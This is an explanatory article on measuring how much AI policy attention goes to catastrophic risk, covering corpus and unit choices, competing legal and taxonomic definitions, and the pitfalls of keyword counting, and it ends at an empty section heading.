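# Measuring the share of AI policy attention devoted to catastrophic risk

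## What an attention share is and why people compute one

An attention share is the fraction of government activity and policy research on artificial intelligence (AI) that concerns catastrophic risk. To compute one, a researcher gathers a set of documents, speeches or people, decides which of them address catastrophic risk, and divides their number by the total. If members of a parliament introduce 50 bills on AI in a year and 4 of them address catastrophic risk, that parliament's attention share for the year is 8%.

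Catastrophic risk here means frontier catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass casualties, comparably large damage or loss of human control from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People define this category differently, and the share depends on which definition they use.

Funders choosing among problems often ask how neglected each one is, meaning how few resources it already receives, and they see a low share of attention as a sign that extra money would go far. Advocates of stricter rules for frontier AI can cite a low share as evidence that legislators have left a gap. A high share would help their critics, who think that catastrophe already gets too much attention, and discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs too little. Scholars have a more general interest in what AI policy covers. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* describes a collection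 of AI laws, bills and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) hope the collection will help show, among other things, which harms AI rules commonly cover and which they neglect, and they expect civil-society groups to use it for advocacy about gaps.

### Attention as political scientists count it

The method comes from political science. For their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced how much attention the US media and Congress had paid to nuclear power, pesticides and other topics. They went through more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings. From each title or abstract they noted only the date and a little else, which was enough to show an issue's rise and fall over decades. According to Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman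 (2019), in *The Comparative Agendas Project*, the pair then asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a database of every congressional hearing since 1947, and the foundation turned them down on the ground that the job was impossible. The idea grew into the US Policy Agendas Project, which now offers records of over a million federal government activities. Researchers in more than a dozen countries keep similar records.

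Counting activities is a sensible way to measure attention because agendas have limited room. A committee can't use the same morning for a hearing on chatbots and children and one on bioweapons. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls attention a scarce resource and describes a "serial shift", in which an institution that handles many issues in parallel through its committees and offices must turn to one issue at a time to reach a decision. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, conclude that where capacity is limited, attending to a problem already gives it priority. Bills, hearings and speeches are evidence of that attention. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021), for example, treat committee hearings both as a way to spread information through Congress and as an output of attention to issues.

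A count of this kind does not show which side anybody took. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a bill that sets a minimum wage, which may not be left-wing because it may lower an existing minimum or also make it easier to dismiss workers. Coders would need to know the context well to sort such bills by position, so the project sorts them only by issue and leaves positions and framing to researchers who want to add them. Similarly, a bill to license developers of frontier AI models and a bill to forbid such licensing would each add one to the count.

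The count also doesn't measure how serious a problem is. Jones and Baumgartner argue that governments respond to signals out of proportion to their strength, sometimes ignoring a problem for years and sometimes overreacting to vague signs of one. This is partly because issues compete for attention, so a warning that leads to action in a quiet year may lead to nothing in a year when other issues fill the agenda. A low share for catastrophic risk could therefore mean that legislators think the risk is small, or that they think it is large but were busy with other issues.

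### The four choices behind a share

Researchers divide by the total because raw counts depend partly on how much is written overall. If legislators write twice as many AI bills as the year before, the number on catastrophic risk will probably rise too, even if their priorities have stayed the same. The Policy Agendas Project's *CQ Almanac Codebook*, a set of coding rules for an annual chronicle of Congress, recommends proportions over absolute counts for comparisons across time because the volumes vary in size and the stories vary in length.

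In symbols, the share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $i$ runs over everything in the corpus, $c_i$ is 1 if item $i$ addresses catastrophic risk and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the weight that the researcher gives the item. Somebody has to decide what goes into the corpus, what counts as one item, when $c_i$ equals 1, and how large $w_i$ should be. None of these decisions has a default that everyone accepts.

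An attention share depends on the corpus, the set of documents being counted. If legislators introduce 200 AI bills, 10 of them on catastrophic risk, and enact 8, of which 1 is on catastrophic risk, the share is 5% of the bills and 12.5% of the laws. If the same legislators introduced 10,000 bills on all subjects, the share of those is 0.1%. Even counting "all AI laws" requires a rule for what qualifies. Arnold and colleagues include only instruments that "directly and substantively" address AI. They exclude bills that mention AI only in their "findings of Congress", as well as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but would include a recent regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI. This rule keeps the archive manageable but can exclude relevant laws. A law requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous pathogens might do more against AI-assisted bioweapons than most AI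 bills, but it would not be counted if it never mentioned AI.

The **unit of analysis** is what the researcher counts as one item. Suppose a dataset contains 60 stand-alone AI bills, 3 of them on catastrophic risk, and a defence bill with forty sections on AI, one of which deals with AI and biosecurity. A researcher who counts the defence bill as one document, and treats one relevant section as enough to include it, gets 4 out of 61, or 6.6%. A researcher who counts the forty sections separately gets 4 out of 100, or 4%. Splitting the bill can also raise the share. If ten of the forty sections dealt with biosecurity, the share would be 6.6% for whole documents and 13% for sections. This problem arises in the United States, where Congress passes a huge defence authorisation act every year with AI provisions scattered through it. Arnold and colleagues divide these acts into separate instruments,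 by section or subsection.

The **category rule** determines whether a text belongs to the category. Many researchers borrow a list of risks whose categories may not fit their question. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks named in 74 existing frameworks into domains and subdomains. One subdomain combines cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. Suppose a corpus of 100 bills has 9 on criminals who use AI to write ordinary malware, 2 on AI-designed pathogens and 1 on systems that escape human control. The subdomain would cover 11 bills, the 9 on malware and the 2 on pathogens. A rule that requires mass casualties or loss of control would cover 3, and only the 2 pathogen bills would satisfy both rules.

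**Weighting.** Most counts give every item the weight 1, which makes a two-page resolution equal to a major statute. Scholars of policy agendas sometimes count sentences or budget money instead. Consider a ministry that issues four notes of 5 pages each on various AI matters and one plan of 80 pages on catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has 20% of the documents and 80% of the pages. Which figure is better depends on what the reader wants to know: pages come closer to the effort that the officials spent, documents to the number of occasions on which they took the subject up. (Neither says much about money.)

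### One label or several

A category rule must also specify how many categories a text can have. In single-label coding, every text gets exactly one. The Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) works this way, with 20 major topics and 220 subtopics. Coders pick the "single predominant, substantive policy area", so a mental health care programme for returning veterans goes under mental illness, not veterans' affairs. In the rare case that two areas carry equal weight, the coder picks the one with the lower number, a guideline the codebook calls arbitrary. Appropriations for several departments with different major topics go under general government operations.

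The single label makes it hard to measure attention to a risk that cuts across policy areas. Under the codebook, for example, coders place a bill on the public-health side of bioterrorism under health promotion, a bill on attacks against crops under animal and crop protection, and a bill on attacks against nuclear plants under nuclear energy. Anyone who wants the total for terrorism has to search across the topics. Bills on frontier catastrophic risk would similarly be scattered across health, defence, energy and technology. The 1,000-page defence bill would count as defence, and the coding would not record its biosecurity section.

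Multi-label coding lets a text have as many categories as apply. AGORA's annotators read each instrument and decide separately whether each of 77 codes applies. The codes cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and fields of application. Arnold and colleagues report that in May 2024 the median instrument had 8 codes and the most heavily coded one had 43. Some institutions use both single-label and multi-label coding. According to *Find Bills by Subject and Policy Area*, a Congress.gov help page archived in 2017, analysts at the Congressional Research Service give every bill exactly one of 32 policy areas and a varying number of subject terms from a list of 1,004. The set of labels can be chosen independently of how many each text may have. For example, Rogers (2026) describes a commercial bill tracker, BillTrack50, that uses the categories of the agendas projects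 but assigns a bill to more than one of them where its contents call for it.

When a document can have more than one label, the shares need not add up to 100%. Of 10 AI bills, 7 might address bias, 6 privacy and 2 catastrophic risk. The shares are then 70%, 60% and 20%, which add up to 150% because several bills address more than one topic. Both bills on catastrophic risk may also address privacy, so the share of bills that address other topics could be higher than 80%. A researcher could also divide by the 15 labels instead of the 10 bills, which gives catastrophic risk a share of 13% and makes the shares add up to 100%.

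The choice of coding method affects the dispute between advocates and critics. Under single-label coding, one category can gain share only if another loses it, so any rise in the share for catastrophic risk will look like displacement of other concerns, whatever the legislators had in mind. Under multi-label coding, the shares for bias and catastrophic risk can rise together. A critic who wants to show that one subject displaces the other needs evidence beyond single-label shares, which would look the same whether or not displacement occurred.

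### From a mention to enforcement

A text can address catastrophic risk in one clause or in eighty pages of duties and penalties, so it helps to distinguish four levels of attention. The weakest is a mention. The second is substantive treatment, where the text explains the risk or sets out what somebody should do about it. The third is a binding obligation, where the law requires a person, company or agency to act. The strongest is enforcement, where an authority checks whether they have acted and imposes consequences if they have not.

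Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, use a scale that separates a mention from substantive treatment. A document scores 1 for a given risk if the risk is absent, 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 for "good coverage", which requires explicit measures with clear procedures and typically takes at least a paragraph. The document has to address the risk itself, so a description of how an agency supervises AI counts as coverage of governance failure only if it also explains how the supervision might fail. The researchers use these scores to compute breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that reach good coverage.

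A document can cover a topic well without creating an obligation. Hung and colleagues' corpus includes proposed as well as enacted documents, and even a detailed bill binds nobody if it never passes. They therefore describe their results as a measure of documentary attention and warn that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance. AGORA's codes come slightly closer to measuring obligation. Annotators consider only operative text, which excludes passing mentions, and they record whether an instrument provides incentives for compliance, such as fines or subsidies. But they work from the instrument's text, which can show that a law allows fines but not whether an agency has ever imposed one.

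An attention share depends partly on the kind of document it is computed from, because some forms of attention are easier to give than others. In *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, Bevan and Jennings compared executive speeches, laws and budgets in the United States and the United Kingdom from 1951 to 2003 with what the public named as the most important problem. Speeches followed the public's priorities more closely than laws or budgets did. They attribute this to friction, since a head of government can add a paragraph to a speech far more easily than a legislature can pass a statute. A sudden rise in attention to catastrophic risk in speeches would therefore not by itself be a reason to expect the same rise in laws.

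Suppose that 30 of 100 AI documents mention catastrophic risk, 12 treat it in substance, 3 impose a binding obligation, and an agency has enforced 1. Breadth is 30%, and depth is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The attention share is 30%, 12%, 3% or 1%, depending on the strength required, so an advocate who quotes 1% and a critic who quotes 30% have both calculated it correctly.

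## Deciding which texts count as catastrophic risk

A coder deciding whether a bill addresses catastrophic risk needs a rule that separates catastrophic risk from the other issues people call AI safety. Three definitions, from narrow to wide, cover most of what researchers and advocates mean by the term.

The narrow definition counts only loss of control over AI, meaning systems that deceive, resist or escape the people responsible for them. It excludes any harm that people do with AI they control, however severe. The middle definition adds misuse that causes mass harm and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, but still excludes ordinary crime, biased decisions, lost jobs and small accidents. The wide definition adds anything labelled AI safety or AI security, whatever the size of the harm.

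Each definition contains the one before it, so the narrow share can never exceed the middle share, nor the middle share the wide one. The table applies them to seven provisions. SB 53 is a California law of 2025. The other six provisions are examples from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, an analysis of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. (The Observatory is the Georgetown group that runs AGORA.)

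| Provision | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to plan for models that evade control or help make weapons | yes | yes | yes |
| Review of methods to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks | no | yes | yes |
| AI Security Center at the National Security Agency | no | no | yes |
| Military systems that can operate autonomously without GPS | no | no | yes |
| Evaluation of cybersecurity products for the Defense Department's mobile devices | no | no | yes |
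| Research on detecting manipulated or synthetic content | no | no | no |
| Grants to teach AI and other subjects to junior officer cadets | no | no | no |

The share is 14% on the narrow definition, 29% on the middle one and 71% on the wide one. The examples are hand-picked, so the percentages don't measure how common each kind of law is.

A wide count also depends on who labels the texts. The passage the Observatory quotes from the mobile-device provision doesn't mention AI. It counts because AGORA's annotators tagged it as security, and a researcher going by the statute's wording might leave it out.

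### Safety and security

AGORA's annotators apply the "safety" tag when a law addresses an AI system's potential negative impact on human life, health, property or the environment. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives as examples provisions on operating without GPS and on AI-enabled biological attack. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so it covers both a drone that might crash into somebody after losing its satellite signal and an engineered pathogen that might kill millions.

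AGORA has a separate code for harm to physical health or safety, but it doesn't isolate large harms either. Arnold and colleagues distinguish harms from risk factors, which are characteristics that make an AI system more likely to cause harm. The physical harm code includes death, injury or a reduction in lifespan, and their example of a qualifying text is a rule on clinical testing for a device that detects gastrointestinal lesions. A researcher who kept only the laws with both codes would therefore still include some on medical devices.

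"Security" can mean protecting an AI system from attackers or protecting a country from what an AI system makes possible. The AI Security Center deals with the first, and its functions include guidance against techniques for defeating AI systems and advice on adopting AI securely. The biological attack review deals with the second, but the Observatory lists it under safety. More than half of the laws with AGORA's security tag address risks to cybersecurity.

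The two meanings overlap when an attacker could steal a dangerous model. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires large developers to describe how they secure their unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Someone who stole the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon could use it for that purpose. So a coder can't exclude security provisions just because they concern computer security, and has to consider what an attacker would gain if the protection failed.

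A keyword count can also change when an institution changes its name, even if its work stays the same. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Suppose 20 documents a year mention the British institute by name, another 20 mention the American one, and none of them contains anything else on the subject. A search for "AI safety" would find all 40 documents a year before the changes and none afterwards. Adding "AI security" to the search would bring back the British documents but not the American ones, because the new American name contains neither phrase.

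Researchers can avoid this by treating the old and new names as one entry. They can also ignore the names and, like Hung and colleagues, count a document only if it addresses the risk itself.

### *Anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the titles of China's Cybersecurity Law (*Wangluo Anquan Fa*) and its Work Safety Law (*Anquan Shengchan Fa*). The neighbouring words usually make the meaning clear, but in a phrase like "AI *anquan*" they may not, so the translator has to choose. A count of "AI safety" in English translations will therefore partly reflect translators' choices.

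The word can also cover more than either English term usually does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises a Chinese framework that divides "safety risks" into those inherent in models, data and AI systems and those that arise in applications, including cognitive and ethical risks. Under the wide definition, the whole framework would count because of its label, while an American document on the same ethical risks might not count at all. The narrow and middle definitions are therefore safer for comparing China with an English-speaking country, since both depend on what a text is about.

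### Frontier and systemic risk

A provision can regulate frontier models without addressing catastrophic risk, because "frontier" describes a class of models or companies and not a kind of harm. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model that gives its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

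The California legislature recognises in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Drafters can also change the test for which models a law covers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required computing costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and lawmakers then adopted California's version.

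Frontier catastrophic risk requires both a highly capable general-purpose system and a very large harm. Many texts mention only "AI", without specifying the type of system. A provision on AI-enabled biological attack, for example, could cover chatbots or specialised software for designing proteins. A reasonable codebook rule is to count such texts unless something in them restricts them to specialised systems, because otherwise the coder would have to guess what the drafters meant.

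"Systemic risk" is a legal term in the European Union, defined in Article 3 of the AI Act as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

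In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the danger that one institution's failure will spread to others and bring down the financial system. A central bank's paper on traders who all rely on similar AI models could discuss systemic risk at length without discussing the risk that the Act defines. Chin notes that some overviews of AI risk use the term differently again, treating systemic risks as a separate class from malicious use and malfunctions. A terrorist's use of an advanced model to help with a biological weapon would be a systemic risk under EU law but malicious use in those overviews.

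The phrase "systemic risk" can also be a label for a model. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them if its training used enough computation. A notice about the paperwork for these models could therefore use the phrase repeatedly without discussing any harm.

### How large a harm, and whose fault

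Statutes give more exact tests than most writing on AI policy. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

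- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The 2026 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition. The governor signed the original act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

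| Definition | People harmed | Damage | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, California and New York | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | or more than $1 billion | a frontier model contributes materially |
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | no number | no number | the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | one death, or serious harm to one person's health | or serious harm to property or the environment | an incident or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
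| Catastrophic risk, Chin | for example, several million deaths | or severe disruption to the global order | not part of the definition |

A threshold of several million deaths is tens of thousands of times higher than a threshold of 50. A policy paper on an attack that might kill 500 people would address catastrophic risk by California's standard but perhaps not by Chin's, and the attack would far exceed the EU's minimum for a serious incident. Most policy texts don't estimate casualties, so a coder usually has to judge what scale of harm the authors have in mind. A threshold of 50 makes that judgment easier than one in the millions, since few texts on biological weapons or power grid attacks concern incidents that would injure fewer than 50 people.

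Because California's rule covers only single incidents, it excludes diffuse harm. If a faulty model contributed to ten deaths in each of twenty separate accidents, 200 people would have died, but no single accident would reach the threshold. The damage test, however, can include events in which nobody gets hurt, such as an autonomous theft of $2 billion. Falling share prices don't count as property damage. New York's act excludes losses of equity value, and a California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists a similar exemption.

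"Materially contribute" is a fairly low standard, since the model needn't be the only cause or even the main one. California and New York exclude risks from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook would not qualify. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. These exclusions make sense for a law that imposes duties on companies, but a researcher who copies them into a codebook will drop texts about government use of AI, which may be highly relevant.

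SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. A coder who applied the 50-person test to every sentence would mark that passage as outside catastrophic risk, although the legislature included it to help manage such risk. It is better to apply the 50-person test to the harm that the whole text addresses.

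### Mapping the definitions onto the MIT taxonomy

*The AI Risk Repository*, compiled by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, groups AI risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains: discrimination and toxicity (3 subdomains), privacy and security (2), misinformation (2), malicious actors (3), human-computer interaction (2), socioeconomic and environmental harm (6), and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems (6). Five of these subdomains match the three definitions most closely.

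| Subdomain | Joins at | Relevant part | What else it takes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | narrow | systems that deceive people, seek power or copy themselves | any system that conflicts with ethical standards or its designers' goals |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | middle | weapons development, cyber-offence, self-proliferation | persuasion and political strategy |
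| 4.3 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | middle | chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | cheaper malware |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | wide | unauthorised access to dangerous models | ordinary data and privacy breaches |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | wide | failures in critical applications | any system that performs unreliably |

The choice of subdomains makes a large difference to the count. Of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, 38 mention subdomain 7.1 and 332 mention subdomain 2.2.

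Weapons and mass harm is numbered 4.3 on the MIT AI Risk Repository's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, and in Hung and colleagues' paper. Slattery and colleagues number it 4.2 in their 2026 article and use 4.3 for fraud and scams. Someone who applied the website's number to the article's list would count fraud instead.

Loss of control is also broader than subdomain 7.1. Chin separates sudden from gradual loss of control. The gradual kind has more in common with subdomain 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI systems. But 5.2 also covers people who feel disempowered or whose mental skills decline. A researcher with a narrow definition has to decide whether to include 5.2, which would mean reading each text to remove the ones on personal dependence. Leaving 5.2 out is simpler but would miss a document that warned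 of governments slowly handing their decisions to AI systems.

One text can belong to several subdomains, so adding up the subdomains' shares can overstate the middle share. If 10 documents mention subdomain 7.1 and 20 mention subdomain 7.2, the number that mention at least one could be anywhere from 20 to 30. To find the exact number, researchers need the codes for each document, not just a published table of totals.

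Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository doesn't capture how severe or how likely a risk is, so ordinary malware and engineered pathogens can share a code. The rule therefore needs both a list of subdomains and a test of severity, such as California's threshold, which the coder applies to each text in those subdomains.

### Cases near the boundary

Subdomain 4.3 explicitly includes lethal autonomous weapons, so a coder relying on it would put every text about them under the middle definition. That seems wrong for most such texts. A drone that recognises tanks with specialised software isn't a general-purpose system and is unlikely to cause mass deaths. A provision on its use belongs under the wide definition if it concerns the drone's safety. A text on giving a general-purpose model command of a large force would qualify under the middle definition, and also under the narrow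 one if it dealt with commanders losing the ability to stop the model.

The MIT taxonomy puts election disinformation under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1), which is not among the five subdomains above. It would rarely meet California's test, because a manipulated election need not injure anyone or damage property. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes negative effects on democratic processes among systemic risks. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that providers must always assess. Under the middle definition, a bill that requires labels on fake campaign videos should not count. Coders could reasonably disagree about a text on models so persuasive that they could shift the politics of whole countries, since 7.2 lists persuasion as a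 dangerous capability.

The classification of texts about critical infrastructure depends largely on who or what causes the damage. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts laws on strengthening the electric grid and on countering drone swarms as addressing harm to infrastructure. A law on making the grid's AI software more reliable would fall under the wide definition. A text about criminals using an advanced model to attack the grid, causing a blackout that kills hundreds, meets the middle definition as mass-harm misuse. The same attack might fall outside California's definition, because SB 53 covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the criminals might direct every step.

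Power concentration is the hardest of the four cases. The MIT subdomain for it, 6.1, covers concentrated power and resources that lead to an unfair distribution of benefits. It would include both a bill on the market share of cloud companies and a paper on a general who uses AI to seize a state. The bill clearly isn't about catastrophe, but the paper might be, because Chin's definition of catastrophic risk includes severe disruption to the social and political global order. The general would still control the AI, though, so the narrow definition doesn't apply, and the middle one applies only if the paper also expects mass casualties or comparable damage. Researchers who regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe should add a separate category for it, because none of the three definitions was designed to cover it.

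### Whether to count widely or narrowly

The best argument for a wide category is that much of the work that could prevent a catastrophe doesn't mention one. For example, one legal provision that the Observatory describes allows a federal agency to set up testbeds to study what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack. Engineers who learn there how ordinary systems fail may also learn something about dangerous ones, but a narrow definition would exclude the provision. Supporters of a wide category can also argue that nobody knows how a catastrophe would happen, if one happens at all. Chin finds that overviews of catastrophic AI risk seem to select and group their risks fairly subjectively. A researcher who excludes robustness from the start is therefore basing the count on one view of how a catastrophe is likely to happen.

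The case for a narrow category is that a wide one can grow without any more attention going to catastrophic risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that security was the most common risk-related tag in the laws it analysed, and thinks this probably reflects the number of defence documents. If next year's defence act contained twenty more provisions on protecting military computers, the share measured with the wide category would probably rise. A funder deciding whether to pay for research on AI systems that deceive their testers might wrongly conclude from that rise that the subject was already well covered.

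The testbed argument is about effects, however, while an attention share measures the topics people took up. A testbed might help to prevent a catastrophe even if nobody in Congress had catastrophe in mind. The wide definition is therefore a poor basis for claims about attention to catastrophic risk, though it can still be useful as an upper limit. The middle definition with a severity test is a better default because it includes the weapons and large-scale attacks that California's legislators, for example, treated as catastrophic alongside loss of control.

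The narrow definition is the right one for claims about loss of control, but it tends to leave very few texts. If 2 of 200 bills qualify, one more raises the share by half, from 1% to 1.5%, and a single disagreement between coders can do the same.

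## Counting by keyword

Searching for keywords is the easiest way to compute an attention share. A researcher lists terms that stand for catastrophic risk, searches a corpus of AI documents for them, removes duplicates, and divides the number of documents that contain at least one term by the total. This can take as little as an afternoon, even for a corpus too large for anyone to read.

Duplicate texts can substantially change the measured share. The US House and Senate often consider identical bills, and a legislature may publish a bill again at each stage. If a corpus of 100 texts contains five versions of one bill on catastrophic risk and nothing else on the subject, the share is 5% with the duplicates and about 1% (1 in 96) without them.

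### Precision and sensitivity

A word list can flag documents that don't address catastrophic risk, and it can miss documents that do. Precision is the fraction of flagged documents that truly belong to the category. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the fraction of documents truly in the category that the list flags. If $TP$ is the number of correct hits, $FP$ the number of false hits and $FN$ the number of relevant documents missed, then

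$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

In a corpus of $N$ documents the true share is $(TP+FN)/N$. Multiplying it by sensitivity gives $TP/N$, and dividing that by precision gives $(TP+FP)/N$, which is the share the search reports. So

$$\text{keyword share} = \text{true share} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}}$$

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 AI documents, 40 are truly about catastrophe. One researcher searches for "existential", "superintelligence" and "catastrophic". Another uses a broader list that includes "safety", "security" and "frontier".

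| | Narrow list | Broad list |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 20 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| False hits | 4 | 262 |
| Precision | 83% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 95% |
| Keyword share | 2.4% | 30% |

The true share is 4%. The broad list finds almost every relevant document, but the share it produces is much further from the true figure. This problem is common with rare subjects. The corpus has 960 irrelevant documents, so a list that flags only 5% of them produces 48 false hits, more than the 40 relevant documents in the corpus.

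A keyword list can also give the right share by accident. If 40 of 1,000 documents are relevant, a list that flags 20 of them and 20 irrelevant ones gives the correct share of 4%, because the misses and false positives cancel out. Its precision and sensitivity are both only 50%. Half of the flagged documents are irrelevant, which would matter to anyone who then asked which party had written them.

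### False hits and missed documents

Some false hits come from words with several uses. "Catastrophic forgetting" is a technical term for a model losing old skills as it learns new ones, and a newspaper publisher might call chatbots an existential threat to journalism. Others come from names and standard phrases. A search for "security" matches any document that mentions the Department of Homeland Security and any hearing transcript that introduces a witness from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

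Quoted titles can also cause false matches. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title. Many search tools reduce words to their stems, so a search for "security" may also find "secure". The search would then flag every document that cites the order by title, including one that only lists it among the orders a later president revoked.

Negated and dismissive mentions are harder to classify. A keyword search flags both a sponsor who says her bill on hiring software "has nothing to do with superintelligence" and a senator who spends ten minutes arguing that catastrophic risk is science fiction. The senator has arguably addressed the risk, since an attention count includes arguments on both sides, but the sponsor hasn't. Somebody therefore has to read the passages and apply a rule.

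Keyword searches miss documents mostly because people can describe a catastrophe without using any of the expected words. A bill that requires developers to test whether their models can help people make nerve gas might never contain "catastrophic" or "existential". Translation adds to the problem, both because some words are ambiguous, such as *anquan*, and because a comparison between countries needs a separate keyword list for each language, and the lists may perform differently. If the true share is 4% in both countries, but sensitivity divided by precision is 0.6 for one list and 1.2 for the other, the measured shares will be 2.4% and 4.8%.

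King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, argue that researchers usually choose keywords in ad hoc and biased ways. They asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, for words that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 Twitter posts containing "healthcare". The median list had 8 words. The participants suggested 149 different words in total, but 66% of these appeared on only one person's list, and no two lists were the same.

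King and colleagues repeated the exercise with posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, then used each person's list to retrieve posts and measure their average sentiment. Depending on the list, a researcher would have concluded that the posts were extremely negative, slightly negative or fairly positive. The participants knew about the subject, and almost all the words were recognisably relevant once somebody had thought of them. The researchers attributed the gaps in the lists to a known quirk of memory, in which recalling a few items from a set makes it harder to recall the rest.

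### When the vocabulary changes

The words for a subject also change over time. King and colleagues give the example of "gay marriage", which supporters now often call "marriage equality". After the Boston bombing, many people followed the news on Twitter through the hashtag #BostonBombings and missed later posts when local users switched to #BostonStrong.

A change in vocabulary can produce a false trend. Suppose the true share for catastrophic risk stays at 4% for five years while writers switch from "superintelligence" to "loss of control". If the narrow list's sensitivity falls from 50% to 25% and its precision stays the same, the keyword share falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, and attention seems to have halved. A change in vocabulary can also produce a false rise. As "frontier" becomes the ordinary name for the most advanced models, more documents about their price or energy use will contain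 it, so the keyword share will rise for any list that includes the word.

Word choice can also vary with opinion, as in the marriage example. People who worry about AI catastrophe may write "existential risk" where sceptics write "doomerism". A keyword list drawn from the first group's writing would undercount the second group's, even though both discuss the same subject.

### Filtering speeches in the British parliament

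A University of Helsinki project, which Ajda Pretnar Žagar describes in *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, shows how much a keyword count can depend on filtering, even with only two search terms. The team searched speeches in the British parliament from 2015 to July 2022 for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,025.

More than 250 of these speeches came from 2018. One reason was a Lords committee report on AI, which the government debated that April. Another was that AI was a fashionable phrase that year, and many politicians included it in lists of new technologies alongside the internet of things. A count of speeches gives a contribution to the Lords debate the same weight as a mention in such a list.

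The team began with whole speeches, then kept only the sentences that mentioned AI, because the rest of a speech was often about something else. This choice could greatly change a count of catastrophic risk. Searching only the AI sentences avoids false hits such as a speech that mentions AI in hospitals and later warns of catastrophic flooding. But Pretnar Žagar found the isolated sentences much harder to interpret and had to keep returning to the full speeches.

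The researchers then sorted the sentences into four groups, centred on healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. They updated the data with 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024, and a topic on the risks of AI appeared in the new analysis. Pretnar Žagar calls this an encouraging shift and notes that it coincided with the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted in November 2023.

The shift may well be real, but the selection rule changed at the same time. The older speeches were included if they mentioned AI anywhere, while the newer ones came only from debates with AI in the title. Members in a debate about AI have time to discuss its risks, whereas someone who mentions it in passing usually doesn't. The number of groups could also matter. The University of Helsinki team fixed it at four, and a small topic can disappear inside a larger one. Applying the title rule to the years before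 2022 would help show how much of the change came from the politicians and how much from the selection rule.

### AI mentions in the Stanford AI Index

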